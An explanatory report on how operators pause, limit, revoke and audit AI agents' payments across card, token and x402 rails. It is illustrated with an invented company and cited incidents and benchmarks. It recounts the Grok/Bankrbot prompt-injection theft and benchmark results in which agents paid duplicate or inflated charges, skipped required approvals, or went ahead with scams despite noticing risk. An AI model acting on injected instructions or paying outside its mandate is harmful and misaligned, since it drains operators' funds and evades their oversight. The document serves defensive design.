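# Stopping and tracing the spending of AI agents: pauses, limits, credential revocation and audit trails

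## How AI agents pay, and who can stop them

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and carries it out by calling other software. Many agents can now pay for things, and companies use them to buy data, parts, software and computing time. The operator is the company or person that runs the agents and answers for what they spend. When no employee enters the payment details, the operator needs a way to halt one agent's spending while the other agents keep working, and a way to establish afterwards what the agent bought and on whose authority. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides the second need into five questions: who authorised the action, under what mandate (a statement of what the agent may buy), with which seller, whether the seller delivered, and how anyone can retrace the action later.

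Payments by AI agents became ordinary commercial products in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reported that Mercury, a financial technology company, launched cards for agents in August, so an agent no longer has to use an employee's card. By November Ramp, Corpay and Sunrate were doing much the same, using spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies to control agents' spending, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Here, a credential is anything that lets an agent pay: a card number, an API key (the password one program presents to another), an access token, a signing key or a signed mandate. The payment rail is the system that moves the money, such as a card network or a blockchain.

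Payment lanes make a selective stop possible. A lane is one agent's route to money for one purpose, with its own credential, budget and off switch. The switch has to sit at an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each payment. An instruction in the agent's prompt to stop spending is not enough, because the model may misinterpret it.

The examples use an invented company, Fennick Instruments, which makes laboratory sensors and runs three AI agents. The research agent buys data through x402, a method of paying for individual web requests. It spends about 0.10 dollars a minute and has a budget of 200 dollars a day. The procurement agent buys parts with a virtual card limited to 5,000 dollars a month and 500 dollars per purchase. The coding agent buys model usage (calls to AI models), up to 300 dollars a day.

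### A purchase by virtual card

At 13:58 the procurement agent orders 180 dollars' worth of connectors from a supplier's website. It pays with a virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card. In this example the payments company Stripe is the issuer, so it supplies the card and approves or declines each charge. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes how an operator gives each agent its own card, caps spending per purchase or per period, restricts the card to certain kinds of merchant, and attaches labels such as the agent's name and the order number.

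The agent types the card number into the checkout page, and the supplier's request to charge 180 dollars travels over the card network to the issuer. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the operator's balance covers the amount, that the card is active and that the spending limits allow the charge. If the operator has set up a server to review charges, Stripe then forwards the request to that server, which has two seconds to approve or decline. If the server doesn't answer in time, Stripe applies a default that the operator chose beforehand.

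The issuer's approval is the authorization. At this point, Stripe has reserved 180 dollars of Fennick's balance, but no money has moved. The supplier collects the money by sending a later request, the capture, and the transfer itself is the settlement. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, capture usually happens less than 24 hours after authorization, though hotels, airlines and car rental firms may take up to 31 days.

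Card status and spending limits apply only to authorizations. Stripe warns that a capture on an approved authorization always succeeds, so after an operator freezes an agent's card, money can still leave it the next day for purchases already approved.

### A purchase by scoped token

If the supplier accepts scoped payment tokens, the agent can pay for the same order with one. A scoped payment token stands in for a payment method and works only for one seller, up to a set amount, until a set time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the steps for its version, the Shared Payment Token. Fennick's software picks a payment method (here, the procurement agent's virtual card), names the supplier, caps the token at 180 dollars and sets an expiry time. The agent gives the token to the supplier, which uses it to create a payment, and Stripe notifies both sides. The payment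 is still a charge on the card, so authorization, capture and settlement follow as before.

Some products require a person's approval before the agent can pay. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a consumer wallet from Stripe in which the agent files a spend request explaining the purchase. The agent receives a one-time card or token only after the owner approves the request.

The seller never learns the full card number. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, it sees the card's brand and last four digits, the token's limits, the amount captured so far and sometimes a risk assessment. A token stops working when the seller has used up its amount, when it expires, or when the seller closes it or the issuer revokes it. The amount limit is the useful one for a runaway agent, because a 180-dollar token pays for only one 180-dollar order. A repeat order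 needs a new token, which gives the operator's software another chance to refuse.

Visa and Mastercard supply a broader variant, the agentic network token. According to Stripe, quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, this token reflects what the customer asked for and works at any seller that accepts agentic payments, rather than at a single seller.

### A purchase by x402

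The third route replaces checkout pages and cards with a stablecoin, a digital token on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed the x402 protocol for these payments and named it after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". TechInformed reports that the Linux Foundation launched a foundation for x402 in April 2026 with support from Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm.

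Fennick's research agent wants a data file that costs ten cents. In the order that Coinbase gives, the payment runs like this:

1. The agent requests the file.
2. The seller's server replies that payment is due, with the price, the recipient and the payment options it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The server asks a facilitator, a go-between service, to verify the signature, and then does the work.
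5. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server returns the file with a confirmation.

Cloudflare's *x402* explains that the facilitator holds no funds. It broadcasts a transaction that the payer has already signed. The signature serves as the authorization, and there is no separate capture step days later. Coinbase says settlement takes about 200 milliseconds on Base, one of the blockchains in use.

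Each signature covers a single transfer of a specific amount, according to Fireblocks, a wallet provider. Avalanche adds that the signature contains a start time, an end time and a random number that the stablecoin's software accepts only once. In a variant called "upto", the payer signs a maximum amount and the seller charges for actual use.

This market is still small, and most of the spending comes from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted 52.7 million dollars across 198.9 million settlements since May 2025, or about 26 cents each, with 99.6% of the value in the stablecoin USDC. After removing self-payments and other suspect flows, Hodge attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining 25.6 million dollars to agents. The 0.6% figure may be too low because it excludes agents that repeatedly pay one seller a fixed price.

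Hodge observes that nobody reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the broadcast, so the stop has to come before the signature. AgentCore payments, which AWS opened to general use in August 2026, places it there. The operator creates a payment session with a budget and an expiry time. According to AWS's *Process a payment*, the service validates the request, checks the budget and only then signs. After the session expires or the budget runs out, the service denies further requests, according to AWS's *Create a payment session*. The agent never sees the raw wallet credentials. If it held the signing key, it could pay without passing the budget check.

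### Who can say no, and on what information

Several parties handle each payment, and each can refuse it at a different moment.

| Party | What it can stop | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | New card charges, unused tokens, new x402 signatures | The task, the agent, the budget and the requests that reach its own systems |
| Card issuer | Authorizations, before approval | Merchant, amount, fraud signals and the operator's labels on the card |
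| Wallet service | x402 payments, before signing | Price, recipient and remaining budget |
| Card network | Authorizations in transit and its own tokens | Merchant, amount and card or token |
| Merchant | The order itself, and a card charge it has not yet captured | The goods, the delivery details and limited payment details |
| x402 facilitator | Payments that fail verification | The signed transfer |

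An issuer can refuse a whole class of payments regardless of what the cardholder wants. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported in November that JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when the customers have handed over their card details. Card networks want more selective controls. Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* reports that Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president and chief technology officer, wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, so that a person can still refuse.

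In certain card programs, the network decides in the issuer's place, using preset rules, when Stripe doesn't respond in time. A charge the network approves this way may go through even if Stripe declined it. After approval, the merchant has most of the power to cancel a charge. According to Stripe's *Issuing* help page, merchants make most reversals, and an authorization that isn't reversed expires if the merchant doesn't collect the payment.

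None of these outside parties knows whether Fennick needs the connectors. Stripe knows that a familiar supplier is charging 180 dollars, and the supplier knows what the customer ordered, but only Fennick knows that an identical box is already on its way.

### The incident at Fennick

The 13:58 order was genuine and brought the month's card spending to 2,600 dollars. At 14:00 the procurement agent placed the same order again, and it kept doing so every two minutes. Someone in the finance department noticed at 14:10 and ordered a pause at 14:13, which took effect at 14:15.

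By then the agent had placed eight repeat orders, the last at 14:14, for a total of 1,440 dollars. Two of them came after Fennick knew of the fault. The agent had broken no limit, because every order was under 500 dollars and the month's card spending, at 4,040 dollars, was under 5,000. If no one had intervened, the card would have declined the fourteenth repeat order, at 14:26, when the month's spending had reached 4,940 dollars. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. The fault is plausible, since agents in the *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) paid again in 52 of 108 cases where a seller requested a repeat charge.

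### Pausing, lowering, rotating, revoking

People tend to use these words loosely, and in an emergency the differences cost money.

A pause temporarily stops new payments in a lane and keeps the lane's settings in place. On a Stripe card, the operator sets the status to inactive, and the limits, labels and card number stay as they were. Pausing suits Fennick's case because the fault is in the agent, not the card, and the company will want the lane back once an engineer has fixed the agent.

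Lowering a limit lets the agent keep spending, but with tighter restrictions. Whether this helps depends on which limit the operator lowers. If Fennick had cut the per-purchase limit from 500 dollars to 200, the repeated 180-dollar purchases would all still have gone through.

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and then disables the old one. It is used when a card number or key has leaked, because the thief's copy stops working while the agent continues with the new one. Rotation at 14:10 would not have stopped Fennick's own agent, which would have received the new number and kept ordering.

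Revocation permanently withdraws a credential or permission before it expires. The operator cannot reinstate a cancelled Stripe card and has to issue another. Revocation is right for a stolen credential or a retired agent, but it creates unnecessary work when a fault takes only an hour to repair. None of the four acts reverses a card authorization that the issuer has already approved.

### Why not switch everything off?

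Using a master switch at 14:13 might have prevented the 14:14 order and saved $180. It would also have stopped the research agent, which had spent only about $1.50 since the trouble began, and left the coding agent's work half done.

The more serious problem is that the card still works after the agent is stopped. The supplier holds nine approved authorizations, only one of them genuine, and can capture all nine without further action by the agent. A merchant that has the card number on file can also submit new charges. If the agent had signed up for a subscription, renewal charges could continue. Stripe allows recurring charges even on expired cards, and tells operators to end them by canceling the card or deactivating the cardholder.

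The shutdown can even remove a safeguard. If the server that approves or declines Fennick's card charges runs on the same system as the agents, it goes offline too. After two seconds without a response, Stripe applies the default setting, which may be to approve the charge. An operator who cannot tell which agent is at fault may still have to shut them all down, but the card needs to be frozen separately at the same time.

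## What goes wrong when agents spend

Paying twice for the same thing, as Fennick's procurement agent did, was one of the two most common failures in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. Three researchers at BlockRun, a company that connects software to AI models, published the benchmark in November 2026. They gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks. In each task, an agent had to buy data from simulated sellers, stay within a client's budget and file an expense report. The agents spent real money, and every purchase settled in the stablecoin USDC through x402, so the researchers could compare the transfers on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

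Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those contained a payment or budget error. Paying twice was the main fault in 55 runs, and paying more than the listed price was the main fault in another 55. Some sellers deliberately charged twice, and agents paid the repeat charge in 52 of 108 cases. Some also deliberately quoted more than their own list price, and agents paid the higher price in 60 of 343 cases.

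In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had each spent half of a 2.4-cent budget when a seller asked them to pay again for a company filing. Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent. Opus refused and bought the filing from another seller for a full cent. A client who looked only at the totals would have wrongly preferred Sonnet, which spent 1.3 cents to Opus's 2.2 but failed the task.

The budgets were tiny, and each model had only one scored run per task. The researchers planted the traps, so 52 in 108 is not an estimate of how often agents pay twice in ordinary business. BlockRun also operates the gateway that all 12 models ran through, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The differences between models are more informative than the overall rates because every model faced the same tasks.

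### Two losses from live wallets

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger about $300 in cryptocurrency and sent roughly $450,000 instead. Its operator, Nik Pash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and put 5% of the supply in the same wallet.

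The agent's session later crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, and the agent relearned its habits from old transcripts, including giving money to people who asked, but not the fact that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about 320 dollars for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought some tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

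Nobody had attacked the agent. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* valued the tokens at about 441,000 dollars at the time but reported that the recipient sold them for only about 40,000, so the sum is partly a paper loss. The original deposit was still a poor guide to what the agent could lose, because the wallet held far more than Pash had put into it.

The second loss did involve an attacker, who on 4 May 2026 manipulated Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, into posting a transfer instruction on the social network X. Bankrbot, which carries out cryptocurrency transactions from written commands, including public X posts, then made the transfer. Its maker, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that uses the service, and the money came from Grok's. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* put the loss at roughly 150,000 dollars. The OECD's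 incident record, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), gives a range of 150,000 to 200,000 dollars.

Bankr said in a statement quoted by BeInCrypto that it held no keys to the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. Bankr's founder added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. In practice, the wallet had no operator to set a limit or order a pause.

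Bankr once guarded against this by ignoring replies from Grok, but its developers left that rule out when they rewrote the software, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. They have since added a stronger block and pointed wallet owners to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies. About 80% of the money was returned. A group representing the token's community told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return it only after people had obtained his personal details.

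### Telling the failures apart

Both incidents involved one large transfer, but Lobstar Wilde paid the intended person far too much, while Bankrbot paid someone who should have received nothing. An operator who misidentifies the fault may choose a stop that doesn't help.

An agent can overpay because it misreads what is owed. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four leading models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 should have paid two suppliers one installment each, but in five of eight attempts it paid off their remaining balances, overpaying by 21,320 dollars. Sometimes the agent lacks the information to get the amount right. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a resort whose booking page listed a nightly rate but no tax information, so the agent could not tell whether the stay fitted the budget.

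Money goes to the wrong recipient when an agent trusts a fraudulent seller. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by sending them on ordinary errands to 363 rebuilt scam websites. The six models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of tasks. They did so in 28% of the scams that involved payments but only 2% of those that requested passwords, card details or access to a wallet. In 220 of the 492 successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead.

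A payment can also be for the right amount and go to a genuine seller, but still not be what the company wanted. PYMNTS notes that approval to renew with a named supplier doesn't cover a cheaper quote from another seller. Umoh describes an agent that books a nonrefundable flight within budget but for the wrong date. In Rupawalla's tests, nine tasks required approval. On those tasks, three of the four models paid without approval or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 attempts altogether. The fourth, Grok 4.7, never did either.

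A thief who steals an agent's credential can spend money even if the agent is working correctly, and stopping the agent may not stop the thief. When Bankr received reports of compromised wallets, it halted transactions as a precaution and only later established that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*.

In a runaway loop, each payment may look reasonable, but the agent makes too many of them. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial company encountered a corrupted record and kept trying to repair it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about 50,000 dollars, or over 800 dollars a minute. At that rate, the fifteen minutes Fennick took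 to stop its procurement agent would have cost more than 12,000 dollars.

The table matches each failure with a way to stop it and a record to trace it. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that an agent's own account is insufficient evidence, so the records need to come from systems the agent cannot edit.

| Failure | Stop it calls for | Record that would reveal it |
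|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | Pause the lane, then refuse a second payment for the same order | Two payments matched to one order or delivery |
| Overpayment | Refuse any charge above the agreed price; lower the per-purchase limit if the excess is large | The seller's quote or the amount owed, beside the amount paid |
| Wrong recipient | Pause the lane, then allow only approved recipients | The intended recipient, beside the account or address that received the money |
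| Purchase within the limit but outside the agent's purpose | Pause the lane, then require a person's approval for that kind of purchase | The task and its approval, beside the item bought |
| Stolen credential | Revoke the credential, or rotate it if the agent must keep working | A payment with no matching request from the agent |
| Runaway loop | Pause the lane automatically when payments come too fast; set a cap that does not refill | The time of each payment and the task it served |

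To catch overpayments and payments to the wrong recipient, the operator has to check individual payments rather than totals. In another of Rupawalla's tasks, agents had to divide 40,000 dollars among three business partners. In fifteen attempts by two of the models, the agent overpaid one partner by 165 dollars and underpaid the other two, but the payments still added up to exactly 40,000 dollars.

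### Why a spending cap catches few of them

A spending cap checks only the amount, and in most of these failures the amount is ordinary. If a supplier charges Fennick 230 dollars for the 180-dollar connectors, the payment passes both of the card's limits. A 180-dollar payment to an impostor, or for parts that nobody needs, also passes. A thief who copied the card number just before 14:00 could have spent the 2,400 dollars left for the month in five purchases without exceeding either limit.

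Caps work better against very large errors. A 500-dollar limit on each of Lobstar Wilde's transfers, enforced by software outside the model, would have blocked the 450,000-dollar gift. CryptoSlate judges that a daily or per-transfer limit could have reduced or blocked the Bankrbot loss too, depending on where the owner set it.

A spending cap limits how much an agent stuck in a loop can lose, but it may take hours to stop the agent. Suppose Fennick's research agent buys data around the clock and at 14:00 begins spending one dollar a minute, ten times its usual rate. It has spent 84 dollars since midnight, so it reaches its 200-dollar daily budget at 15:56. By then it has wasted over 100 dollars, and it can't buy more data until the next day, even if an engineer fixes the fault at 16:00.

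A cap must also stop further spending once the agent reaches it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reported that an agent used by Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, wasted 1,000 dollars on tokens, the units in which AI companies sell model usage. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, adds that Jenkins had set the agent's wallet to charge his card another 1,000 dollars whenever the balance reached zero. This setting fixed the size of each refill but did not limit the total.

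Writing the budget into the agent's instructions is weaker still. In their explanations, some of the agents that fell for scams in Wu and colleagues' test treated the user's spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or for payments to private individuals, but the researchers found no clear association between an explicit budget and a decision to proceed. In tests on three of the models, a short warning that some websites may be scams cut the rate at which agents were deceived by 24 percentage points, though it also cut the rate of completed tasks on legitimate sites by three points.

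### Will better models make these controls unnecessary?

There is good evidence that better models make fewer payment errors. In the *Agent Money Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed one payment task, and none made a payment or budget error. The earlier Claude Fable 5.1 passed 72 tasks and made such errors in four. An operator who chooses a model carefully can avoid many of the failures Fennick suffered.

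Some operators will choose other models to save money. GPT-6 Luna passed only 36 tasks, but it cost about 7 cents per task in model usage and data, compared with $1.43 for Fable 5.2. That difference matters to a company whose agent buys ten-cent files. But operators can save money without accepting such a low score, since Gemini matched Fable's score for 28 cents per task. They can't tell much from a model's name about how it will handle money. Sellers tried nine times to charge Opus 5.5 twice for the same data, and it never paid the second charge. Sonnet 5.5, from the same company and with the same version number, also faced nine such charges and paid every one.

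Success on one kind of payment also doesn't guarantee success on another. Rupawalla also tested Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that had passed 78 tasks in the *Agent Money Benchmark*. In one banking task, the agents had to credit a customer for returned payments and collect the processing fees. Opus subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged them again separately in five of eight attempts, Gemini and Sol did so in seven, and Grok 4.7 did so in all eight. The duplicate charge came from two steps that each looked correct, not from a dishonest seller asking for a second payment.

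This was one task out of 50, and Rupawalla cautions that the results do not describe banking work in general. But even a very low error rate matters when an agent buys often. Fennick's research agent buys one ten-cent file a minute, or 1,440 a day, so one error per thousand purchases would produce more than one bad payment a day.

Other failures don't depend on the model making a mistake. A thief can use a copied card number whichever model the agent runs on. Jenkins chose the automatic refill, Bankr's developers dropped the block on Grok, and the resort left the tax off its page. Lobstar Wilde is a mixed case because a software fault made the agent lose track of its balance, but a more careful model might have checked how 300 dollars had bought 52 million tokens.

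The *Agent Money Benchmark* recommends giving each model spending authority according to its measured performance and also checking receipts and prices before payment. Combining the two is sounder because a good model makes fewer bad requests and an outside check can refuse those that remain. In one setting of *APort Vault* (2026), a simulated bank with such a check, only 25 of 34,972 evaluations ended in a transfer that the rules did not permit. However, the check's list of approved recipients could confirm where the money went, but not whether the person requesting it was entitled to it.

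## Dividing spending into lanes that can be stopped one at a time

An outside check can refuse only the payments that pass through it, and an operator can stop one agent without stopping others only if that agent spends through a channel no other agent needs. Both depend on how the operator set up the accounts and keys before a problem occurs. The operator first lists every way each agent can reach money, then gives each combination of agent, purpose and budget its own credential, and finally looks for anything the resulting lanes still share.

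### Listing the routes to money

Cards and wallets are easy to list, but an operator who works only from a list of agents will probably overlook some less obvious items, such as a card number that a supplier keeps on file, an automatic refill like the one Jenkins had set up, or a deposit from strangers like the one in Lobstar Wilde's wallet. It helps to also check which credentials can draw on each bank account, card balance and wallet.

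At Fennick, the research agent has one stablecoin wallet. The procurement agent has its virtual card, any scoped tokens made from that card, and the copies of the card number that suppliers have saved.

The coding agent is harder to stop by freezing a card. It holds an API key for an account with a model provider, which charges a second virtual card 300 dollars each morning to top up the account. If Fennick froze that card at noon, the agent could still spend the credit already in the account, so disabling the key is the better way to stop it. But all three agents run on models from this provider, and if they share one key, disabling it leaves the other two without a model. Each agent therefore needs its own key and, if the provider allows it, its own prepaid credit. Without separate credit, a loop in the coding agent could use up what the others run on.

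### One credential for each agent, purpose and budget

Two agents that share a card can't be stopped separately, because freezing the card stops both. A single agent's purchases should also be separated by purpose. If Fennick later asks the procurement agent to book couriers too, and the charges go on the parts card, freezing that card over a fault in parts ordering also leaves finished sensors in the warehouse. Separate budgets matter when the same agent does the same kind of buying for different payers. If the research agent buys data both for a customer's project and for Fennick's own use, and the customer's money runs out, only the customer's project should stop.

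For now, Fennick needs three lanes:

| Lane | Credential | Limit | Source of the money | What stops this lane alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent, data | Payment session on its own wallet | 200 dollars a day | Stablecoins in the wallet | Ending the session |
| Procurement agent, parts | First virtual card | 5,000 dollars a month, 500 per purchase | Stripe balance | Freezing the card |
| Coding agent, model usage | Its own API key, with the second virtual card paying for top-ups | 300 dollars a day | Stripe balance | Disabling the key, and freezing the card to prevent more top-ups |

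### What the lanes still share

The two cards draw on the same Stripe balance. Suppose it had stood at 1,700 dollars at 14:00, when the procurement agent began repeating its order. By 14:14 the eight repeats would have reserved 1,440 dollars and left 260. Unless someone had added money, the next morning's 300-dollar top-up would have failed and the coding agent would have stopped, although nobody had paused it. Fennick's server would have received no advance notice of the failed charge, because Stripe checks the balance before it contacts the server.

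The cards may also share a cardholder, the person or company in whose name the operator holds them. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a limit on the cardholder applies to the combined spending on all of that holder's cards. If Fennick put both cards under one cardholder with a limit of 12,000 dollars a month, and the procurement agent spent its full 5,000, only 7,000 would remain for model usage. That would cover 23 daily top-ups, and the 24th would fail even though the coding agent had stayed within its budget.

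Giving each agent its own cardholder removes this conflict. A company that still wants to cap total spending can easily add a shared limit. At Fennick, that limit should be at least 14,300 dollars, the sum of both lanes' budgets in a 31-day month. It would then never interfere with normal spending, but would still restrain an extra card that someone created by mistake.

An administrator key is more dangerous to share, because whoever holds it can reopen a stopped lane or raise the limits on all of them. The Stripe key that Fennick's software uses to freeze a card can also unfreeze it and raise its limit. Stripe also lets agents create cardholders and cards on accounts with that access, so an agent with this permission could replace a card that Fennick had just frozen.

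AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* addresses the same problem by dividing permissions among roles. The role that creates payment sessions and sets their budgets cannot pay, and the role that pays cannot create sessions. AWS warns operators not to combine the two, since anyone holding both could escape any limit by opening a new session with a bigger budget.

Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* recommends giving the agent a dedicated login that can sign payments from a single vault (an account in Fireblocks' wallet service) but cannot change the spending rules. Fireblocks also advises requiring two people to approve any rule change, so that one compromised administrator can't loosen the rules unnoticed. The second approval could slow the response to an emergency. Fennick would want a stop that one person can use alone, so it shouldn't rely on rule changes to stop an agent.

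### Four arrangements compared

If each agent has its own Stripe card, the operator can freeze one card and leave the others working. A new card with no limits set gets a default limit of $500 a day. Stripe also offers single-use cards, which limit a lane to one task or session.

One card label in Stripe's sample names an allowed merchant, but it blocks nothing unless the operator's own server reads it and declines the charge. Stripe's built-in controls restrict spending by type of business and by country, but its controls for individual merchants are only in private preview.

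In AWS's service, a session holds the budget and the expiry time, while a wallet holds the money. AWS's *ProcessPayment* shows that each payment request names the session and the wallet separately, so several sessions can draw on one wallet. Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* notes that companies can set up a wallet once and reuse it across agents. If two agents each have a 200-dollar session but their shared wallet holds 250 dollars, the first can spend 200 and leave the second with only 50. The two agents also share the wallet's signing permission. AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* says that payments fail until the wallet's owner has funded it and allowed the agent to sign.

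The payment request also has a field for the agent's name, but AWS provides it for monitoring. The budget belongs to the session, so each session is a lane. AWS lists permissions for creating, viewing and deleting sessions, but none for suspending them. An operator who wants to stop an agent for an hour would have to delete its session and create another later.

Short sessions can limit how much an agent overspends before anyone intervenes. Suppose Fennick used AWS's service and gave the research agent, which normally spends 6 dollars an hour, a new 8-dollar session every hour, or 192 dollars a day. In the earlier example, where a loop starts at 14:00, the agent would use up that hour's session at 14:08 and the next at 15:08. By the time an engineer fixed the fault at 16:00, the agent would have spent 16 dollars instead of 116, and it could resume work immediately.

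A scheduled program would have to create those sessions, since the agent must not. AWS has an option that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default spending limit. Anyone who turns it on should test whether it creates a new session when the old one reaches its limit, because that would repeat Jenkins's mistake with the refilling wallet.

Fireblocks recommends a separate vault and login for each agent, or for each team's agents. A hijacked agent then can't reach another agent's funds, and the operator can revoke one agent's access without affecting the rest. According to Fireblocks, the vault's balance is a hard ceiling on what the agent can spend. If Fennick put 200 dollars in the vault each day, a complete failure of the spending rules would cost it 200 dollars, while the same failure could cost 6,000 if it put in a month's money at once. Within that balance, an agent pays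 whatever the seller quotes unless a rule forbids it, so Fireblocks also suggests capping each payment at, for example, one dollar, which would still allow Fennick's ten-cent files.

Ramp's *Payments* explains that an agent needs no identity of its own, because it uses the cards, funds and permissions of the employee who connected it. A fund is a budget with its own spending limit, merchant rules and approvals. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the agent gets a new card number for each purchase. The number works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after the first authorization or 12 hours, whichever comes first.

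An administrator can cut off a single connection between an agent and Ramp. Ramp's *Manage connected AI tools* describes a page that shows who created each connection, when it expires and when it was last used. The operator can also suspend or terminate a fund through the API, according to Ramp's *Cards and funds*.

Two agents connected by the same employee are harder to stop separately. Both can draw on the same fund, and suspending it would stop both agents and the employee's own purchases from it. If the employee loses permission to connect AI tools, all of that employee's connections stop working. Fennick could get close to separate lanes by having a different employee connect each agent and giving each employee a different fund. That would also make one person answerable for each agent.

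Suspending the fund might still leave an agent with another way to spend. Ramp's x402 payments, which are in early access, come from a separately funded wallet, and Ramp warns that the controls on cards and funds may not apply to it.

| Arrangement | What the operator can stop alone | What several agents may still share |
|---|---|---|
| One card per agent | One card | The card balance, a cardholder's limit, the server that reviews charges |
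| One payment session per agent | One session | The wallet and its permission to sign |
| One vault per agent | One agent's login | The administrators who set the spending rules |
| An employee's connection | One connection, or one fund | The employee's funds and permissions |

### Where the check has to sit

Every payment should have to pass the spending check. If a card number or signing key works without the check, an agent can use it to bypass the check. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes two ways spending could go wrong without an attacker: an agent may mistake a response for permission to spend, or repeat a payment after an unexpected retry. AWS therefore runs its budget check in its own infrastructure.

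Checks on the agent's own machine are weaker. One setting in Fireblocks' agent software makes the payment tool show a preview and refuse to sign until it receives a second call marked as confirmed. The agent could make that second call itself, so the setting helps only if a person has to approve the payment before the second call. Fireblocks treats such settings as extra protection and relies on rules enforced in its own service, which still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's machine.

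*APort Vault*, published in September 2026, measured how much protection a check on the payment path adds. The benchmark replayed 4,371 attacks that people wrote in a public competition against 14 models acting as payment agents in a simulated bank. Each model ran in two conditions. In one, the bank carried out every transfer the model requested. In the other, a deterministic check (a program that applies fixed rules without using a model) examined each request first.

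The main comparison covers the settings in which the rules allowed payments to some recipients and not others. With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 evaluations ended in a transfer that the rules did not permit. With the check in place, none of 69,297 did. The totals differ because some evaluations were never completed, but of the 68,970 matched cases, 105 ended in a prohibited transfer without the check and none did with it. The 140 include the 25 transfers in 34,972 evaluations mentioned earlier, which happened without the check.

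A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. The attacks behind the second figure came from only 790 competition sessions, and attempts within a session tend to resemble each other. One session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures. *APort Vault* therefore counts sessions rather than evaluations. If the true failure rate per session were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 790 independent sessions would be (1 − *p*)^790, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/790, or 0.38%. The benchmark uses this value of *p* as its upper bound.

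The check denied only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, and 25,370 evaluations behind its score of zero contained a successful payment, so it did not score zero by refusing everything. All those requests came from attacks, so the test doesn't measure how often the check would block an ordinary purchase.

The person who designed, ran and analysed the benchmark also founded the company that develops the check. But the published data let others recount the results, and the main figure comes from the transfers themselves rather than from anyone's judgement. A more substantial objection is that five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfer even without the check, so it made no measured difference for them. The check would still matter to an operator who uses one of the other nine, or who can't be sure that the next attack will resemble these.

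Checking only recipients and amounts would not have stopped Fennick's eight repeat orders, because they all went to an approved supplier for a permitted sum. Stripe suggests also looking for an unusual number of charges in a short time. If Fennick's server had declined any charge that matched an approved one from the same supplier within the past hour, it would have refused all eight. It would also have refused a genuine second order for the same amount, which someone would have had to approve by hand.

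### When the check itself fails

When the operator's server misses Stripe's two-second deadline, Stripe approves or declines the charge according to the operator's timeout setting. If the operator never set up a server, Stripe approves any charge that has passed Stripe's own checks. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* describes Autopilot, a feature in public preview that replaces the timeout setting with rules agreed in advance and also covers invalid replies. The authorization's history then shows that Autopilot made the decision, so the operator can find those charges later.

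Suppose Fennick's server had the repeat-order rule but crashed at 14:00. If Stripe is set to approve purchases when the server times out, the repeat orders go through until the card's monthly limit stops them, at a cost of 2,340 dollars. If Stripe is set to decline them, it refuses the first repeat, but also every genuine card purchase until the server recovers.

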